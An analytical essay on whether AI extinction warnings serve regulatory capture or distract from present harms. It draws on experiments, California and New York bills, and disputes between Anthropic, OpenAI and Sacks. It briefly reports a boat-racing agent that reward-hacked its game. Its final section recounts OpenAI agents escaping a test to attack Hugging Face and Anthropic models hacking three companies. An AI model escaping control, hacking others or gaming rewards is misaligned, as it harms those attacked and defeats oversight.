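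The Nature editorial of 29 June 2023 is more careful about motives. It compares the talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, which suggests an intention to deceive, but its two main objections are about consequences. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argues that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, so that debates about biased decisions on welfare or asylum are "starved of oxygen". It gives no measurements of either effect. Andreessen feared nearly the reverse of the first effect that month, namely that alarm would bring more regulation than start-ups could survive. Nature and Andreessen could both be partly right if fear led governments to license future models and neglect present uses.

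*Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, replied to the editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This answers the suggestion that people should stop talking about extinction, but leaves open whether they could talk about it in a way that took less attention from welfare claimants.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader argument in a 2024 paper about a group of movements they call TESCREAL. Torres's *TESCREAL* explains that the acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements look forward to technology that will transform human beings or carry intelligent life into space. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper traces much of the drive to build AGI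 to ideas rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and alleges that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. It also makes the pretext charge directly, saying that people in this movement use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

The history may explain where some of these people's hopes came from, but a warning can be correct regardless of its origins. The grouping is also too broad to explain the warnings, because it includes both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to ban it. Torres has written that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". If so, the shared vision can't explain why one group warns about AI and the other laughs at the warnings.

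The charge about accountability is stronger, because anyone can check it against actual cases. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, structure or training data, citing both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders therefore could not check the data for bias or stolen work. OpenAI admitted the commercial reason, so this was hardly a deception, but concern about safety did help to justify secrecy about a present harm.

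Other critics have said more about executives' motives. Undark published the argument that industry leaders sacrifice far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by repairing the damage their products already do. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* noted that Altman signed the extinction statement while the EU was preparing rules on present uses of AI, and suggested that the timing may not have been a coincidence. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker claimed that technology leaders know that fear of distant calamities can draw attention away from present harms.

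The motive is plausible, since giving a speech is cheaper than redesigning a product. OpenAI's lobbying over the AI Act, described earlier, also suggests that it preferred rules for future models to rules for its current ones. But a company can know that a warning might draw attention away from present harms without issuing it for that reason, and direct evidence of the motive would have to be something like an internal memo. If distraction was the plan in Europe, it failed, because the Act the EU adopted in 2024 bans several present uses of AI.

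### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claimed effect on ordinary people. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

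Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real ones in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

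As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
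| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards. After the adjustment, only one of the seven changes is clearly different from zero, and it is an increase. People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

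Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses the limit. The third study did not reproduce it. The third study's published figures imply a range from a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall among Americans like its participants is unlikely. But it included no Britons, so British participants could still account for the earlier fall.

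A more serious limitation is that the control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that drops a story about extinction prints another in its place. If that other story had been about biased welfare decisions, it might have made readers more worried about bias. The extinction story would then have prevented that added worry without lowering anyone's rating below the control group's. Participants could also rate every danger as highly important, but a legislature has time to address only some of them. And they answered after a single reading, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of such coverage.

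*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The data support only the more cautious claim that Hoes made in a University of Zurich press release, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

In a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Some of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding out which message works. Their result suggests that extinction would be a poor subject for anyone who wanted to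 win and keep the public's attention, though it doesn't show that either subject crowds out the other.

### Newspapers, budgets and legislatures

The critics' best answer to Hoes and Gilardi is that they were mainly talking about institutions, not survey participants. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said in October 2023 that the problem was a shift in "valuable resources and legislative attention". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggested that such a shift might happen because institutions have finite attention and people take cues from each other about what deserves it. A few hundred ministers, editors and grant-makers could change their priorities together without any change in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the experiments as evidence against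 a simple effect on individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, looked for signs of distraction in the months after the pause letter. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about extinction. He found that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and that Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In Grunewald's simple statistical model of Google searches, more interest in existential risk went with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly less in copyright,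 but for most subjects he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He admits that the model probably leaves out other causes.

Some of his evidence points the other way. At the British summit of November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those harms, which is a fair reason for one summit to specialise. But the institute that Britain created at the time of the summit later narrowed its focus too. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. National security and a change of political mood may explain that decision better than warnings about extinction do. Still, critics can cite the institute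 as a public body that put the most severe dangers first and explicitly left one of their concerns to others.

Growth in attention to present harms doesn't show whether the warnings distract from them, because ChatGPT made every subject connected with AI more prominent. Suppose a parliament held 10 hearings on AI in 2022, 8 of them about present harms, and 40 in 2023, 20 of them about present harms. Hearings about present harms more than doubled, but their share fell from 80 to 50 per cent. If ChatGPT alone would have led to 30 hearings with the old share, 24 would have been about present harms, so the warnings reduced that number by 4. If it would have led to only 20 hearings, 16 would have been about present harms, so the warnings added 4. As with ITIF's claim about investment, a real test would compare committees, newspapers or funders that were more and less exposed to the warnings.

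Grunewald came to think that whether warnings distract from present harms matters less than it seems to, because people who agreed about how likely and how bad the various harms were would mostly agree about how to divide their attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) addresses the likelihood of extinction directly, examining each step in the argument that rapidly self-improving AI would lead to it. If a step fails, extinction deserves less attention, even if the warnings have distracted nobody.

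### Rules that serve both causes

The two sides ask for many of the same things. Brauner and Chan (2023), two AI researchers, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that worrying about extinction is no reason to stop discussing present harms. The Nature editorial criticized doomsday talk but called for rigorous safety tests before release and independent regulators who could verify a company's data, as drug regulators do. Altman had asked the Senate for tests and independent audits six weeks earlier. The pause letter called for liability for harm caused by AI, and Gebru and her colleagues, in their response, wanted builders to be accountable for what their systems produce.

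These rules overlap because the same measures can address both present harms and the dangers the warnings describe. An inspector with access to a model can test it for racial bias and for help with biological weapons. A duty to report accidents would cover a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match as well as a system that escapes its developer's control. And a company that has to pay for the damage its products do has some reason to look for both kinds of harm before release.

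Measures against present harms overlap only partly with measures against extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias and abuse from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless for preventing it. A rule that applies only to the largest models would miss a small program that wrongly denies people welfare benefits. A government with limited inspectors would have to decide whether to examine the large models or programs like this one first.

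The two sides disagree more sharply about openness. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, so that outsiders could hold them to account. Someone who fears that a model could help to make weapons may want its design kept secret, and safety was one of OpenAI's reasons for not publishing the design of GPT-4. Companies could submit the details to an independent regulator without publishing them, as the Nature editorial proposed for safety data. The regulator could then check the training data for bias or stolen work, but journalists and the people affected would have to trust the regulator.

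## 2024 to August 2026: motives as an argument over legislation

In 2023 most arguments about regulatory capture concerned rules that nobody had yet drafted. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that put most of its burdens on the largest AI developers. Companies now had to take positions on a specific text, and anyone could compare those positions with the motives critics had attributed to the companies.

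### SB 1047

The bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a catastrophe, such as an attack with biological weapons. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor and keep the ability to shut the model down. The version Wiener amended that August required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe or risk lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The bill did not require a licence, so it was milder than what Altman had proposed to the Senate.

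Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which said it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups must pay for outside counsel, so the bill would hold back small firms "to the benefit of big tech". The fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose computing power cost 200 million dollars, that would be up to 20 million and then 60 million, which Google could pay far more easily than a start-up.

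The firm also claimed that the 100-million-dollar threshold would not protect start-ups, because several had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold concerned spending on a single model, not money raised, and a company that can spend that much on one model is small only when compared with companies the size of Google. The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. The draft's threshold for fine-tuning a large model depended only on the number of operations, and Wiener later added a minimum cost of 10 million dollars. The firm's best argument concerned open models. If Meta feared liability for what other people did with modified copies of its models, it might stop releasing them, and even start-ups exempt from the bill would lose a source of free models.

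The same letter reported "widespread concerns from nearly every major developer and investor", which fits poorly with the claim that the bill would benefit big companies. Those companies might have disliked the liability more than they liked the prospect of fewer rivals, but then the bill would have been a poor way for them to capture the market.

Andreessen Horowitz said it was confident that Wiener wanted to protect Californians, and did not accuse him of a hidden aim. It objected that he had called the firm fearmongers. Wiener had said it was misleading to claim that founders might face criminal liability. But the draft required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, so a founder who wilfully lied could have faced prosecution. The firm feared that the rule would also deter honest founders, who would have to swear to uncertain judgements.

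Other opponents looked for financial motives among the bill's backers. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing for AI. Critics said he stood to profit from the audits the bill would require. In July Hendrycks gave up his shares and invited the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. His conflict of interest had been a good reason to scrutinise the audit clause.

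Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for extensive changes in July. Wiener made many of them, including removing a proposed Frontier Model Division, which Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* attributes to industry pressure. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trained large models, said the decision was tough but that California should probably pass the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

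OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it supported the aim of developing AI safely but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported Wiener's answer that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to giving state agencies responsibility for risks from biological and nuclear weapons, but it didn't argue that any of the safety duties was too strict. Preferring one federal law to fifty state laws is reasonable, but none of the federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in the letter would have required it to test a model. They supported a government AI safety institute, computing resources for researchers, and AI education.

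Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, accused Altman of repeatedly calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was proposed. OpenAI could reply that he had asked for a federal agency. Still, the charge of inconsistency is stronger here than the capture charge, because it fits a company that likes to be seen asking for rules but does not want the burden of following them.

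These positions are modest evidence about capture. Suppose a company that wants protection from small rivals would support such a bill with probability 0.6, and any other company with probability 0.3. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that each company has the protective motive should lower it to about 0.36 for OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and raise it to about 0.67 for Anthropic, which supported it. But this calculation is based on the assumption that the bill really protected large companies, and the less it did so, the weaker the evidence from a company's support.

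Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected, among other things, that it applied only to the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener had cited that same cost threshold to reassure start-ups.

### Vance's speech in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). This resembles the defeatism charge, since it treats worrying as an alternative to getting things done. But a country can test models while it builds power plants, and building the plants does not make the models safe.

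Vance also made the capture charge, saying that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often had "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is good advice and the legitimate use of suspicion that Hitchcock defends, because officials would be examining the rule. But six months before the speech, three of the biggest incumbents had opposed the most prominent safety bill in the country. Earlier in the speech, Vance had said that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit incumbents, without distinguishing between kinds of restriction.

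His best example was the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which he said imposed endless compliance costs on smaller firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found some support for this worry. After the law took effect, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google's relative share grew. California's next bill included an exemption for smaller developers, so it would not necessarily have the same effect.

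### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, also by Wiener, dropped the compulsory audits and shutdown ability and relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The bill would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on those risks when they release powerful new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It would also protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it three weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. After it passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

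In Amodei (2025), *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Anthropic's chief executive later wrote that SB 53 exempted any company with annual revenue below 500 million dollars, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. This slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller companies that train models above $10^{26}$ operations must still publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents. But they are exempt from the heavier duties, and a company that wanted to burden start-ups would be unlikely to have proposed exempting them.

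The exemption gives less protection to a start-up that grows very fast. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A company growing at that pace from $100 million would pass $500 million in about seven and a half months, but by then it could easily afford to publish safety documents.

Anthropic did have a commercial interest in SB 53, but it concerned larger rivals. The company said that the law would formalise practices it already followed, and that without such a law developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A developer that already pays for safety work gains if its competitors have to pay too. Anthropic could have this interest and still be sincerely concerned about safety, but citing it is a better argument for opponents than claiming that the law excluded start-ups.

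The New York legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said then that the company had no official position on it, and worried that large fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that the bill didn't apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support.

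| Bill | Who had the main duties | Developers in favour | Developers against or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic | OpenAI, which accepted it after passage |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers spending over $100 million on training | None of those above | Anthropic, undecided |
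| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic, OpenAI | |

OpenAI opposed the bill that required audits, accepted the one based on disclosure, and supported New York's law once its terms resembled California's. This looks more like a company trying to keep its own costs down than one trying to raise its smaller rivals' costs. Anthropic accepted stricter rules than OpenAI did, but it also asked for weaker ones in 2024 and defended small companies in 2025. Neither company's record fits the simple version of the regulatory capture charge.

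### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

On 13 October 2025 Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark argued, people turn on the light and find real creatures, by which he meant powerful systems that nobody fully understands. He said he was "deeply afraid", but also called himself a technology optimist who believed that researchers could make AI work for people.

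Readers can examine two of Clark's reasons without trusting him. One was an experiment that he and Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought a language model trained to be helpful posed the same problem, because its training could reward something slightly different from what people wanted. The other reason was that AI systems had begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors.

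The essay also attributed a motive to the other side. Clark said that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool. He did not name them or give any evidence that they were insincere.

Sacks, who was still Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day on X. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg) and called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

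In support, Sacks could have quoted the essay's passage where Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that companies and officials should have policy ideas ready for one. A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to use fear. But Clark's main proposal was that the public should force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned AI systems. This requirement could burden small firms if it applied to every company, but Clark did not propose that, and SB 53 had placed its main duties on large firms.

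The claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the "frenzy" in state legislatures across the country is also doubtful. Fortune (2024) reported that California's legislators were considering dozens of AI bills in the session that produced SB 1047, and Anthropic spent part of that session asking Wiener to weaken that bill. Anthropic's endorsement may have helped SB 53 pass, but that is a much smaller role than the claim gives it.

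Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues and had supported SB 53 only because the federal government was slow to act. He compared disclosure about AI to the labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules now could avoid the kind of restrictive public backlash that the nuclear industry had suffered. Avoiding a backlash would also protect Anthropic's business, so Clark's reply suggests a different commercial motive from the one Sacks alleged.

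Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, described Sacks's post as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months. Gizmodo mocked Sacks, who had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, for worrying about everyone's regulatory capture except his own.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience with corporate spin and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about whether AI would improve gradually or learn to improve itself. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI may destroy humanity. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried but thought the company made it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Sacks and Shapira both accused Anthropic of benefiting from talk about safety,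 though Sacks thought the danger was exaggerated and Shapira thought the company was adding to it.

Reid Hoffman, a partner at the investment firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman disclosed Greylock's investment in Anthropic. He was also on Microsoft's board. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's politics, calling him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and did not address the effect of SB 53. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in one state to impose laws on the whole country.

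Amodei published his statement on 21 October. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is only a partial answer, because a company could want more start-ups that buy access to its models and fewer that compete with it by training their own. The revenue threshold is a much better defence. Amodei also emphasised Anthropic's government contracts and its agreement with Vance that AI's benefits should be maximised and its harms minimised. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* read the statement as a response to pressure from the White House, which seems right given how much of it concerns the administration.

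### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued its own suspicions about critics in court. Musk had sued the company over its move away from non-profit control, and OpenAI had countersued. In 2025 it served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, a campaign group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53.

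On 10 October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. In it, OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53, which was still before the legislature when the subpoena arrived. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others he had spoken to about its restructuring.

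Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great.

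Encode's brief and Musk's past donations to the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask about him. The demand about SB 53 is harder to explain, because Musk's xAI also trained large models, so a law on frontier developers was an odd way for him to hurt a competitor. Lawyers often draft demands broadly, and this one does not prove an intention to intimidate, but answering such a demand still takes a small group time and money.

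### The political committees

Both sides also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Clark had said that October that his opponents were spending a great deal to convince the public that AI was just a tool. He was right about the spending, but the committee's purpose was to elect sympathetic politicians.

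In November the committee chose its first target, Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. An affiliated committee's early advertisements attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that Lonsdale had co-founded and that works for the immigration authorities. Donors had given money to influence AI policy, but the advertisements gave voters a different reason to reject Bores. This comes closer to a pretext than most of what critics have found in the warnings about AI, though campaigns often attack an opponent on whatever subject works best.

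On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of 20 million dollars to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat. Leading the Future, on the other side, had raised about six times as much the year before. Anthropic's gift was about one day's revenue at the rate Amodei had reported in October, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. The donations show that donors on both sides cared about the outcome, which was not in dispute.

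### Huang, Baker and the charge in 2026

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, directed the charge at Amodei himself. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this and called the claim an outrageous lie.

In January 2026, on the No Priors podcast, Huang said that respected people had done a lot of damage with "doomer" stories about the end of the world. He thought these stories were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that companies should not ask governments for more regulation, and that executives who did so had conflicts of interest.

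The argument about investment resembles the one ITIF made a decade earlier. Huang had a conflict of interest too, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Amodei had campaigned for tighter limits on selling them to China. But his interests were only partly opposed to Anthropic's, because Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to 10 billion dollars in the company.

The same accusations returned in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on Sacks's podcast, All-In. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is second-hand, and its sources are unnamed. Even if Amodei said it, predicting that one company will dominate is different from planning to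 bring that about through regulation.

Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited exemptions based on revenue or training costs, which anyone can check in the text of SB 53. Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI and for opposition to data centres. Amodei attributed the hostility to a lack of trust, and thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

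Sacks then made a stronger argument. He compared a federal AI agency to the DMV, the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues, and predicted that models would have to wait for approval while China faced no such delay. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that China already has some AI rules stricter than America's. But a restaurant doesn't need an inspector's approval for each new dish, so his comparison only partly addresses the worry about delay. Amodei's exemptions don't fully address it either, because under an agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023, a start-up would still have to wait once its models were good enough to compete.

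## September to December 2026: the campaign against "doomers" in the United States

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other companies. By mid-September, several industry leaders were asking for a slower pace and binding rules. President Trump and his allies responded with a campaign against "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some of the accusers held public office, so their claims about motives could influence who inspected AI companies and how.

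### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent no more than four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* reports that he also called for a pause. His post had more than 100 million views within a day. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

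In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access to their offices and systems, that the government regulate the pace of development, and that countries eventually coordinate. In a passage reprinted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he asked for "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", including those unwilling to cooperate. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

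David Sacks asked on his podcast what Coxon had brought forward, and amuseonx answers in *Follow the Power* that Coxon produced no memo, data or hidden incident. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He was giving testimony, and readers had to trust his account of what his colleagues believed and his judgement of where competition would lead, so it was reasonable to ask who he was and who had helped him. This did not apply to Amodei's rules, which anyone could examine without trusting Amodei.

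### The Trojan horse, the hoax and the encyclical

On 14 September Vice-President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* points out that he named no company and did not explain what he thought the companies would gain. In Paris the year before, he had said the gain was an advantage for incumbents. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, described his September remark as a warning about protecting incumbents.

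Nobody can test an accusation that does not state the motive. But Vance was asking for scrutiny, as he had in Paris. He also said that AI obviously had risks, and he concluded only that "we just have to be careful about this".

Trump alleged a political motive, mainly on the part of Democrats. He wrote of "The AI Hoax being perpetrated by the Radical Left Dumocrats" in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also dismissed the industry's warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy.

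The chronology doesn't fit this charge well. Amodei had asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, and he asked for binding rules again in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, agreed with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders that it was too dangerous to go on without a plan. Democrats did use the warnings against Trump before the midterm elections, but that doesn't mean they invented the danger.

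Some of Trump's own senior officials were worried too, and they had no obvious reason to join a Democratic conspiracy against him. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met other officials almost daily for months to discuss the risks and possible safeguards. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks.

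Trump also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. Sacks answered that the rules would cripple their competitors. The two men were on the same side, but Trump's premise that the rules would hurt the companies asking for them conflicts with the capture charge, which depends on those companies benefiting.

The investor Peter Thiel said in speeches in Nashville in late September that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV knew AI was unpopular and were criticizing it because they wanted "to boost their own popularity", according to recordings that Politico obtained and Salon quotes. Obama had called for public oversight of AI, and the Pope had devoted his first encyclical to protecting human beings in the age of AI. Thiel claimed that the Pope needed a popular subject to "distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals".

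Thiel's accusation is a new version of the distraction claim, in which talk about AI hides an unrelated scandal, in this case abuse in the Church. His evidence was that opposing AI is popular. By that reasoning, no public figure could sincerely hold a popular opinion. A wish to distract from abuse would also have given the Church a motive to write about almost any other subject.

### Sacks's cartel

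Sacks, who now co-chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology, made the most detailed accusation. In a post on 13 September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He said they also wanted an approval process that would override their liability for harmful products, and friendly evaluators to police their competitors. If they did not slow down on their own, he would conclude that the request was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

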